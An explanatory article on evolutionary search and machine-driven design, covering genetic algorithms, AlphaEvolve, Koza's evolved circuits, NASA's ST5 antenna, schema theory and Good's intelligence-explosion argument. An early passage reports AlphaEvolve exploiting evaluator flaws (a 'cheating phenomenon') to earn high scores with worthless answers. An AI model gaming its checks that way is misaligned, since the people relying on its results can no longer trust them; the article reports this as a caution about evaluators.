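# Genetic algorithms and machine-driven design as a possible accelerator of technological progress

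## How evolutionary search and machine-driven design work

In machine-driven design, a computer program proposes and selects candidate artefacts (circuits, antennas, molecules, software) while people set the goal and the test. It differs from ordinary computer-aided design, where the computer draws, stores or checks an engineer's design. Researchers have experimented with it since the 1960s. The older methods imitate natural selection, and the more recent ones use trained neural networks, including the large language models that also run chatbots.

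Some people expect programs that design well to speed up invention in general, not just improve products in particular fields. They also predict an improvement loop once these programs design computer chips, algorithms and AI systems. An improvement loop is a cycle in which better designs improve the tools, chips or models that produce the next designs.

### What a design search needs

A design search needs a way to represent designs, a way to vary them, and an evaluator, which is the program, simulation or physical test that scores each candidate. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, describes the problem as a black box with a row of control dials and a single output. The task is to find the dial settings that give the best output. The dials usually interact, so they can't be tuned one at a time.

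Before a program can vary a design's parameters, someone has to encode them, most simply as a string of bits. Ten bits give a parameter 1,024 possible values. Often the number of values needed isn't a power of two. A parameter with exactly 1,200 values, for example, needs 11 bits, which allow 2,048, so whoever sets up the search must decide what the 848 surplus strings mean. The encoding also determines the search space, which is the set of all designs it can represent. If the encoding for a bridge includes only the length and thickness of a beam, the search can't produce an arch.

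A string of L bits has 2^L possible values. A computer can try every string when L is much smaller than 30, the length at which there are about a billion strings. At 400 bits, the space is roughly as large as a chess program's search space, and trying every string is hopeless.

Evaluating candidates is often the slowest part. Whitley points out that if one evaluation takes an hour, running 50 generations of a population of 200 requires 10,000 evaluations and takes more than a year. Parallel computers shorten this considerably. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can use on the order of 100 computer-hours to evaluate a single candidate because it spreads the work over many machines. But the evaluator has to run without human involvement. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that people define the "What?" and the system works out the "How?", and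 they acknowledge that tasks requiring manual experiments are therefore out of scope.

A score is also only a stand-in for what people want. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, when an evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, the search could break the condition between those points and earn a high score with a worthless answer. Any search that is good at raising scores will tend to exploit such flaws, so how far a result can be trusted depends on the evaluator.

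### A genetic algorithm step by step

Evolutionary search is any method that keeps a population of candidates, varies them, scores them and retains the better ones. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary search over strings that encode the candidates, using selection, crossover and mutation. David Goldberg's 1989 textbook on genetic algorithms has a small example that teachers still use. The trace here follows *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a classroom page from the Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Virginia.

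The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. Each candidate number is written as a string of five bits, and its score is its square. The answer is obviously 31, or 11111 in binary, which makes the steps easy to follow. The program uses only the strings and their scores. It starts with four random strings, whose scores average 292.5.

| String | x | Score (x²) | Share of total score | Expected copies | Actual copies |
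|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1.23 | 1 |

TJHSST's *A Simple Genetic Algorithm* describes the first step, selection, as a roulette wheel on which each string has a slot sized in proportion to its score. The program spins the wheel four times and copies the selected strings into a mating pool. A string's expected number of copies is its score divided by the average score, so 11000 should get about two and 01000 will probably get none. In the example, the results were close to the expected numbers.

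In the next step, crossover, the program pairs the strings in the pool at random, picks a random cutting point for each pair and swaps everything after the cut. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth bit gives 01100 and 11001. Cutting 10011 and the other copy of 11000 after the second bit gives 10000 and 11011.

Mutation then occasionally flips a bit. TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm* sets the chance at 0.001 per bit, or about one flip every fifty generations for 20 bits. No flips occurred here.

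The new population is 01100, 11001, 11011 and 10000, or 12, 25, 27 and 16 in decimal. Its average score is 438.5, about 50% higher than before, and the best score has risen from 576 to 729. The new best string, 11011, combines the start of one parent with the end of the other.

The usual explanation for why this should work on harder problems comes from John Holland, who set out the method in a 1975 book. In Whitley's account of it, a population samples patterns as well as strings. For example, two of the original four strings fit the pattern "starts with 1". Their average score was 468.5, or 1.6 times the population's average, and after one round three of the four strings fit the pattern. Every five-bit string belongs to 31 such patterns, so each score gives a little evidence about many of them at once. Researchers disagree about how far crossover builds good designs out of good parts.

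Selection can also discard a digit that the best solution needs. In the continuation of the example on the TJHSST page, the weak string 01100 gets no copies in the next round of selection. The average rises again, to about 585, but the best string is still 11011. Because 01100 was the only string with a 1 in the middle position, crossover can no longer produce 11111 unless a mutation restores that digit. This is partly why practical populations run to hundreds or thousands of strings.

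Genetic programming applies the same cycle to candidates that are programs, or structures that programs build, such as circuits. These candidates can vary in size and shape, whereas the five-bit strings could vary only in their digits.

### Other ways of proposing candidates

Random search draws each candidate afresh, ignoring earlier scores. It fails when good designs are rare in a large space, but it is a useful baseline, meaning an existing method or human result to compare a new method against. More elaborate searches do not always beat it. *Algorithmic Simulation in System Design and Innovation* (Harsh, 2011), a master's thesis at MIT, compared genetic programming with a blind random method for building digital circuits out of simpler ones. Genetic programming did no better than the random method, contrary to Harsh's expectation, and failed to produce the target circuits. Harsh attributed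 this partly to the structure of the task and partly to shortcomings in his own algorithm.

Simulated annealing works on one design at a time. The program makes a small random change and accepts it if the score improves. A search that accepted only improvements would soon get stuck on a design that no single small change can improve, even if a far better one existed. Simulated annealing avoids some of these traps by also accepting some changes that lower the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by D with probability e^(−D/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run, so the search explores widely at first and settles later. A 10-point loss is accepted about 37% of the time when T is 10, and less than 1% of the time when T is 2.

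Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher score. In design, the actions are construction steps, such as placing the blocks of a chip one at a time. The evaluator scores the finished layout, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Unlike a genetic algorithm, which produces a population of designs for one job, reinforcement learning produces a trained model that may or may not do well on the next job with less work. That possible saving is the main reason to train the model.

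Language models can supply the mutations when the candidates are pieces of code. AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues describe it, draws earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt. A language model replies with edits to the code, the evaluator runs the edited program, and promising versions go back into the database. This is still evolutionary search, with a population and selection, but the mutations are, in the words of Georgiev and colleagues, "not random character flips but intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications". Changing a random character in a program nearly always breaks it, whereas a model trained on a lot of code can make a large change that still runs.

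Calling a language model usually takes vastly more computation than flipping a bit. Georgiev and colleagues worked around this by evolving programs that search for an answer instead of programs that state one. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and is scored on that object. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Because a conventional search runs inside the evolutionary one, it can be hard to say how much of a result comes from the language model and how much from conventional computing.

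In all these systems, people design the search loop. *AgentDiscover* (October 2026) makes this point about AlphaEvolve and related systems, where the model only proposes candidates within a fixed procedure. The paper also describes newer systems with looser procedures. One of them, Meta-Harness, has no selection rule. Instead, a coding agent reads every earlier attempt with its score and decides what to change next.

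### The stages of making a chip

Chips matter twice over to the argument about improvement loops, since they are products that engineers can design by search and also the machines on which the searches run. Many results concern only one stage of making them. The stages overlap in practice, and teams go back and forth between them, but the usual order is this:

1. Specification: architects decide what the chip must do and set targets for its speed, power use and cost.
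2. RTL: engineers write register-transfer-level code, in a language such as Verilog, that describes what the circuits do before anyone lays them out.
3. Verification: engineers use simulation and mathematical proof to check that the code does what the specification requires.
4. Layout: software translates the code into logic gates, and engineers and further software position the blocks and gates, route the wires between them, and check timing and manufacturability.
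5. Tape-out: the team sends the finished design to the factory.
6. Fabrication: the factory makes masks from the design and builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers, which takes months.
7. Testing: engineers run the finished chips. A serious fault sends the design back to an earlier stage and then through the factory again.

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to hardware was at the RTL stage. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the system proposed a rewrite of the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, removing unnecessary bits. The new version had to pass verification, and engineers then put it into a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit, Google's own AI chip. This improved one part of the chip, but it doesn't show whether the whole chip was ready sooner, or by how much.

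### The claim in three links

The idea that machine-driven design speeds up technology in a self-reinforcing way combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The first is that machine search finds better designs. A fair test compares them with the best designs that skilled people using ordinary tools would have produced with similar effort.

When machine search speeds up one stage of developing a product, it can save at most the time that stage took. Suppose a chip takes 24 months from specification to tested silicon, with one stage following another, and layout takes three of those months. A program that does the layout in an afternoon saves about an eighth of the total. In general, if a stage takes up a fraction p of the time and a program makes that stage s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With p at one eighth, even an infinitely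 fast program gives a factor of only 1.14. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a chip's fast local memory, where people had previously needed months. The effect of such a saving on the product's schedule depends on what else was delaying it.

The third claim is that the products of one search improve the next, and there are real cases of this. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model it runs on, and Google DeepMind quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Such feedback accelerates progress only if the gain is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

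### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic statement of the loop comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version that people usually cite is six years younger. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packs the reasoning into a few sentences, which come apart into four premises and a conclusion:

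1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those designs become working machines.
4. The new machines are better designers in their turn, so the step repeats.
5. Therefore there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

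Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought this was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, which suggests that he underestimated how hard premise 1 would be to achieve, but this doesn't weaken the inference from the premises.

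Evidence that machine search finds better designs supports a narrow form of premise 2, since a program can beat engineers at one kind of circuit and be useless at everything else. Evidence that it shortens the path to a working product supports premise 3, which Good's short passage leaves unstated. Premise 3 matters most to anyone who expects the explosion to be fast. A related argument, the "speed explosion", which the philosopher David Chalmers discusses in *The Singularity* (2010), shows why. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the new chips. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but the argument also assumes that every stage speeds up along with the processors. If fabrication always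 takes three months, no doubling can take less than three months.

The argument depends most on premise 4, and the evidence that bears on it is feedback from the products of one search to the next search. Premise 4 assumes what Chalmers calls a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this assumption the most promising place to attack the argument. For example, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would still be better than the last, but even after endless generations the total gain would be only about 21%.

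None of the three claims about machine-driven design supports premise 1, and circuit optimisers are certainly not ultraintelligent. Chalmers reformulates the argument without that premise. His version requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, not general intelligence. Systems with more of this capacity must be proportionately better at creating systems with even more of it. Programming ability is one of his candidates. The capacity must also correlate with some other ability that people care about, such as doing science. For machine-driven design, the empirical questions are whether skill at improving chips, algorithms or AI models is such a capacity, and how much scientific and engineering ability rises with it.

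## Evolved circuits, antennas and lenses, 1948 to 2006

The idea of design by artificial evolution is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1948, Alan Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of three possible routes to machine intelligence. Koza points out in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) that Turing described mutation and selection but not a population of candidates or anything resembling sexual reproduction. In the version Turing published in 1950, the experimenter's judgement took the place of natural selection.

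Some of the first working experiments used physical objects instead of simulations. At the Technical University of Berlin in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg put a plate made of hinged strips into a wind tunnel and looked for the shape with the least drag. The plate had five hinges with 51 settings each, which allowed about 345 million shapes. Rechenberg changed the settings at random, measured the drag, and kept the new shape if it had less drag. The plate started out folded into a zigzag and was almost flat after a few hundred trials. A flat plate was already known to be best, so this was a test of the method. His colleague Hans-Paul Schwefel then used the same approach on a nozzle built from interchangeable rings. It produced an oddly bulging shape that no one had predicted and that was considerably more efficient than the original nozzle.

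In the United States, John Holland of the University of Michigan came across Ronald Fisher's 1930 work on the mathematics of natural selection while browsing in a library in the early 1950s. MIT Technology Review's *Unnatural Selection* (2005) reports that the book made him wonder whether people could breed programs the way they breed horses and corn, an idea that led to his own 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Computers still seriously limited the work, and the mainframe his group used in the late 1970s had only 32 kilobytes of memory. In the early 1980s, his student David Goldberg used a genetic algorithm to reduce the power needed to run a natural-gas pipeline, and it performed as well as the software pipeline designers already had.

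### Growing a circuit from a program

Genetic algorithms that use fixed-length strings are poorly suited to deciding how many parts a design should have and how they connect. John Koza, a former student of Holland's who had made a fortune from scratch-off lottery tickets, took up this problem in the late 1980s and became the main promoter of genetic programming.

To design circuits, Koza and his colleagues evolved programs made of building instructions. Each program starts from a bare circuit with an input, an output and a wire that it may change. The program has the form of a tree. The instruction at the top changes the wire and passes the pieces to the branches below, which change them further. Some instructions insert a component, and others divide a wire or connect it to another point. A simple tree might work like this:

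1. The top instruction divides the wire into two pieces and runs a new wire from the junction to ground.
2. One branch turns the first piece into an inductor, which impedes high frequencies. A small formula lower down the branch sets its value.
3. Another branch turns the wire to ground into a capacitor, which drains high frequencies away.
4. The last branch leaves the second piece as plain wire and stops.

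The result is a crude low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. If the last branch repeated the whole pattern instead of stopping, the filter would have a second stage. The computer lists the finished circuit's components and connections, runs it in a circuit simulator and scores it by how closely its behaviour matches the target. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another, so a useful stage can move intact from one design to another.

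In Koza's account of one such filter, the best circuit in the first, random generation had a single capacitor running to ground, which filters a signal slightly. The final circuit was a ladder of seven stages, each with an inductor and a capacitor, and it infringed a patent George Campbell received in 1917. Koza finds that successful runs usually begin with something this small. A random circuit with many parts will almost never have all of them in the right places with the right values.

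The rediscovery gave him a way to test the method. He would specify what a patented device does, but not how, and see whether genetic programming could produce one that did the same thing. The populations were far larger than in textbook examples. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* puts the usual starting population at about half a million random programs.

Koza's group later applied the method to lenses. Optical designers describe a lens system with a prescription, a table of each element's curvature, thickness and glass. The evolved programs wrote these tables row by row, and a simulator scored the lenses. Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built an Invention Machine* describes a run whose target was a wide-field eyepiece for telescopes and binoculars, patented in 2000 by Noboru Koizumi and Naomi Watanabe. The run began with 75,000 random prescriptions, none usable. After 295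 generations, it had produced a lens that did not infringe the patent and had a 65-degree field of view, 10 degrees wider than that of the patented lens. If the population stayed the same size throughout, the computers simulated about 22 million lenses.

This eyepiece was one of six patented lens systems whose functions the group reproduced, after doing the same for six recently patented circuits. Only one design in each set infringed the original patent. Koza suggests that most engineering specifications have many solutions and that the score omits some of the inventor's aims, so nothing directs the search toward the inventor's design. Those omissions also make the comparison with the human design less decisive. If Koizumi and Watanabe gave up some field of view to make their eyepiece lighter or cheaper, a search that ignored weight and price was solving an easier problem.

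### "Human-competitive" results and the invention machine

Koza wanted a standard for success that did not depend on the opinion of people in his own field. He calls a result "human-competitive" if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

1. It was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
2. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new science.
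3. It equals or beats an entry in a database that an international panel of experts maintains.
4. It is publishable as a new scientific result in its own right, even though a machine produced it.
5. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made repeated progress.
6. It equals or beats something that counted as an achievement in its field when someone first discovered it.
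7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
8. It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

By 2010 he had listed 76 such results from many research groups, in fields including quantum computing, antennas, protein analysis and software repair. Some of the criteria are much harder to meet than others. One result from 1996 is a rule for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update according to their neighbours. It did better at a standard task than every rule people had written, which is evidence that a machine search can find better designs. Campbell's filter also qualifies, although engineers had known about it for 79 years. So does a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup.

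Many of the early results were rediscoveries. At the time of the conference abstract *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, the count of human-competitive results stood at 36, and 20 of those designs infringed existing patents or duplicated what the patented inventions did. Reproducing a recent patent is stronger evidence than reproducing an old one, because the human inventor also had modern engineering software. But the inventor also had to see that the device was worth having, while Koza's program was given a specification of what the device should do.

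The same abstract calls genetic programming "an automated invention machine". The best support for this is a US patent from January 2005 on controllers, the devices that hold a quantity such as temperature or speed at a chosen value. Genetic programming had produced three controllers of a new type, as well as tuning rules for the standard type that outperformed two well-known sets. The patent credits Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter, as MIT Technology Review reported, although Popular Science presented it as one of the first to go to a nonhuman designer. The examiner did not know that a computer had produced the designs, and so judged them by the usual requirement that an invention must not be obvious. A patent doesn't show that anyone wants the invention, and Koza was still hoping for one that would succeed in the marketplace.

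New inventions were also hard to recognise. When a reporter asked Koza in 2001 how soon his experiments would produce something no one had thought of, he answered, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it". An expert in the field would have had to examine tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out.

### More computing, better results

Koza's group used five computer systems between 1987 and 2002, each roughly ten times as powerful as the one before. The last was a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II processors that Genetic Programming Inc., Koza's company in California, started up in late July 1999. Koza gives these figures:

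| Computer | Period of use | Power compared with the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Texas Instruments machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

A typical run on the large cluster took a little over three days. The run that led to the patented controllers took almost 29, which Koza counts as another tenfold increase in computing. Over the whole period, computing per run rose by a factor of about 130,000. The results advanced from toy problems to rediscoveries of patented inventions, first from the twentieth century and then from the twenty-first, and finally to new patentable inventions.

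Koza concluded that genetic programming can use faster computers to produce better designs. The number of results follows computing power only loosely. The Alpha system was seven times as powerful as the Parsytec but produced two results to the Parsytec's twelve, though over a shorter time. The change in the kind of result is more persuasive evidence, but the group's software and experience also improved over the same years, and Koza acknowledges that computing effort is difficult to compare across machines and problems.

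If he is right, the pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes for accelerating progress. Each step up in quality took about ten times as much computing as the last, so steady progress in design required exponential growth in computing power. The chip industry supplied that growth through Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, while none of the group's 28 results was a faster processor.

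Koza expected the growth to continue. The runs that reproduced the six recent circuit patents took 80 hours each. He calculated that, with computing capacity doubling every 18 months, each run would take 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty. In 2005 he told MIT Technology Review that in perhaps 20 years genetic algorithms might take over basic design tasks in fields such as electronics and optics, while people moved on to harder problems. David Schaffer, a researcher at Philips, predicted in U.S. News & World Report's *Touched by nature* (1998) that these methods would reach every area of engineering by the middle of the twenty-first century.

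### Thompson's circuit

Koza's circuits evolved in simulation, so they could use only the effects that the simulator included. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, instead tested every candidate circuit on a real chip. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections a computer can reconfigure any number of times.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) sought a circuit that could tell a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer could easily do this with a clock signal or a few external components, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly, and many people thought the task was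 impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 strings. To test one, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts for both tones. By generation 220 the best one more or less copied its input, by 2,800 it was nearly right, and the last stray spikes in its output disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks during which he worked on a different project.

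Thompson had needed more than one attempt to design the evaluator. An earlier version checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and a digital 1, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. The later version measured voltage continuously, but it gave slightly positive scores to circuits that passed the input straight through, and the search would have become stuck on them. He adjusted the formula so that these circuits scored zero.

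The finished circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their own outputs constant. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The transistors weren't working as digital switches for much of the time. In later tests the circuit seemed completely inactive while the input was high, yet it responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made of separate components reproduced this behaviour.

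Because the circuit depended on such details, it performed worse when Thompson moved it. In a different corner of the same chip, the best design lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked over the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced during the run, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening.

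The fragility came from testing every candidate on the same part of the same chip, which gave a design that would work anywhere no advantage over one that worked only there. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he wasn't certain this would work. He also thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, but he did not build a conventional circuit for comparison, and he admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

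### NASA's ST5 antenna

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission that used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to test new technology and measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. The mission's managers had hired a contractor to design the communications antennas by ordinary methods, and a team led from NASA's Ames Research Center evolved an alternative. Because both designs were for the same job, ST5 is the best early case for comparing machine search with professional engineering.

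The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. It had to transmit at one frequency, receive at another, and cover a broad band of directions around the satellite. Linden, Hornby and colleagues decided in advance that it would be a wire antenna with four identical arms. They encoded an arm as a tree of instructions that each either added a straight piece of wire or changed the direction of the next piece. The program built one arm from the tree, copied it three times at right angles, and passed the whole antenna to a simulator.

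The score was the product of three penalties, which the search minimized. The first depended on the voltage standing wave ratio, a measure of how much of the signal bounces back from the antenna instead of going out. A ratio of 1 means that nothing bounces back. The mission required a ratio below 1.2 for transmitting and below 1.5 for receiving. Lowering the ratio past 1.1 did not reduce the penalty further, because the antenna was already good enough in this respect. The second penalty measured the shortfall in signal strength across the required directions, in steps of five degrees. The third counted the directions in which the signal was below the minimum.

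SpaceNews reports that the first design took about 10 hours of computing. According to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team used two evolutionary algorithms with different codings and built the best antenna from each. During flight tests of the antennas, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The satellites then also had to send a signal straight up, which an antenna with four symmetrical arms cannot do because the signals from the arms cancel out in that direction.

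The team limited the search to antennas with a single arm and no branches, because branches had been hard to manufacture precisely. Since the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, the team also stopped scoring designs by their number of weak directions and instead penalized uneven signal strength. It designed and prototyped a new antenna, which looked like a bent paper clip, in less than a month. ST5 launched with it on board on 22 March 2006, and Linden and colleagues call the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

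Each satellite carried two antennas, and the team compared pairs on a full-size model. Two of the contractor's antennas were 38% efficient, one contractor's antenna and one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna also had fewer parts because it did not need the circuit that the conventional design used to coordinate its signals. It took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the contractor's.

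This is good evidence that machine search can beat ordinary engineering practice on a real job, in both quality and effort. But it is a single comparison with one contractor's design, and the team that evolved the winning antenna made the comparison. The problem also suited simulation. Antenna designers rely heavily on trial and error because the equations are little help in choosing which shape to try, but a computer can calculate quite accurately how a given shape will perform.

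### What the engineers contributed

In each of these projects, people had done much of the design before the search began. Thompson chose the task and rewrote the evaluator until the search could make progress. At NASA, engineers who understood why symmetry was the problem decided to switch from four arms to one. The search could not have made that change, because every string in the original coding produced four arms.

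Koza answers part of this objection by arguing that many of the successful codings needed no great insight, because they were the formats engineers already used, such as lens prescriptions and lists of circuit components. Jason Lohn, one of the leaders of the NASA team, had not studied electromagnetism since he was an undergraduate, which suggests that a newcomer with a good simulator can compete in a field that normally takes years to learn. But his colleague Derek Linden had been working on evolved antennas since the 1990s, and the team drew on past experience with wire antennas when it chose the basic form. The simulators also contained a great deal of expert knowledge, and running them took most of the computing time for most of the results on Koza's list.

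Koza's list also can't show how often the method works, because he collected the human-competitive results he knew of without counting failed attempts. It would omit an experiment such as Harsh's, in which genetic programming did no better than random search. The 76 results show that evolutionary search could produce professional-level designs in many fields, but an engineer could not use them to estimate the chance of success on a new problem.

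The first search for the ST5 antenna took about 10 hours of computer time, in a project of roughly three person-months. The rest of the project was work such as setting up the search and building the antenna, and a faster computer would have shortened very little of it.

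## Why evolutionary design stayed a specialist tool, 1990 to 2015

Evolutionary search produced patentable circuits and a working spacecraft antenna, but it did not become an ordinary engineering method. Toffoli (2000) wrote in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that after thirty years genetic algorithms still played "only a modest role" as design tools. Slow computers were part of the reason, but experiments and mathematical results from the 1990s and 2000s also pointed to difficulties that faster computers would do little to remove.

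### The schema theorem

Much of the early confidence in genetic algorithms rested on a theorem that John Holland published in 1975. It concerns patterns that he called schemata. A schema is a string in which some positions are fixed and the others, marked with asterisks, can hold anything, so 1\*\*\*0 covers the eight five-bit strings that start with 1 and end with 0. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives the theorem in this form:

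E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H, t)/f̄(t) × (1 − p_c × d(H)/(ℓ − 1)) × (1 − p_m)^o(H)

Here m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that fit schema H, and E is the expected value. Those strings have an average score of f(H, t), and the whole population has an average score of f̄(t). Each string has ℓ digits, and p_c and p_m are the probabilities of crossover and mutation. The schema has o(H) fixed digits, and d(H) is the distance between the first and last of them. The ratio of scores gives the effect of selection, and the two factors after it account for the copies that crossover and mutation may break.

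In the five-bit example from Goldberg's textbook, two of the four starting strings fitted the schema 1\*\*\*\*, and their average score was 1.6 times the population's. Crossover can't cut a schema with only one fixed digit. With a mutation rate of 0.001, the schema theorem gives an expected count of at least 2 × 1.6 × 0.999, or about 3.2, in the next generation, and the actual count was three.

If a schema kept the same advantage over the average, its numbers would grow exponentially. Holland also calculated that a population of n strings processes on the order of n³ schemata per generation, or about a million for 100 strings. These ideas led to the building-block hypothesis, according to which short schemata with few fixed digits and above-average scores spread through the population, and crossover joins them into larger and better ones.

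The theorem doesn't establish the hypothesis, because it counts the schemata that crossover destroys but ignores those it creates. In the same five-bit example, one starting string fitted 1\*\*\*1. Every possible cut falls between its two fixed digits, and every pair of strings underwent crossover, so the theorem guarantees only that the expected number in the next generation is at least zero. Crossover produced two such strings. As White reports, critics also objected that selection soon changes the population, so a schema's early advantage is a poor guide to later generations. Riccardo Poli and others later derived exact versions that include the schemata crossover creates. But a result that holds for every possible way of scoring strings cannot explain why genetic algorithms do well on some problems and badly on others.

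Any such explanation needs assumptions about the problem. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) identifies two. There must be many short schemata with above-average scores, and these must usually work well together rather than interfere with each other. Researchers often took both assumptions for granted. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) quotes a 2003 criticism that the traditional claims had "no basis in theory". White is more sympathetic and thinks the hypothesis is vague enough to have some true interpretations, though nobody had yet put it in a form that mathematicians could prove or refute.

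### The Royal Road experiments

*The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, by Mitchell, Forrest and Holland himself, proposed a direct test using artificial problems whose features ought to affect how a genetic algorithm performs. The simplest problem, R1, uses strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A block scores eight points if all its bits are 1 and zero otherwise, so a block with seven correct bits scores the same as a block with none. The building blocks are short, they never interfere with each other, and crossover can combine them.

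In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, which work on one string at a time. The simplest flips one random digit and keeps the new string unless it scores worse. Over 200 runs, it found the best string in an average of 6,179 evaluations, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334. The other two never found it within 256,000 evaluations.

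The winning hill climber could wander among strings with equal scores until it completed a block. The team calculated that completing a single block on its own takes about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, a growing share of flips is wasted on blocks that are already finished, so the expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549 evaluations, close to the experimental result.

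The genetic algorithm had a problem the team calls hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its high score makes its copies spread quickly, along with any zeros it has elsewhere. Soon most of the population has the same zeros, and crossing similar strings can't replace them. An idealised algorithm without this problem would need only about 700 evaluations, but it would need advance information about which blocks mattered.

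Mitchell and colleagues used this analysis to design a harder problem, R4, with 128 bits, several levels of blocks and smaller rewards for each advance. This time the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, and sooner. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. So populations and crossover can help, but only with a careful balance between preserving good blocks and maintaining variety. Researchers still disagreed about the reason for the failure on R1, and Howard and Sheppard (2004) noted in *The Royal Road Not Taken* that several different explanations had been offered.

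### No free lunch

The Royal Road results left open the possibility that some other general-purpose method would be best everywhere. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no such method exists if "everywhere" means every mathematically possible problem. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

In this equation, f is a problem, which assigns a score to every design, and d is the sequence of scores an algorithm sees when it evaluates m different designs. The sum over all possible f is the same for both algorithms.

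Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each either works or fails, which gives eight possible combinations of outcomes. If you test A and it works, four combinations remain. B and C each work in two of them, so the result for A doesn't help you choose which to test next. Averaged over all possible combinations of outcomes, random search does as well as a genetic algorithm, and an algorithm that selects for bad scores finds good ones just as fast as one that selects for good scores.

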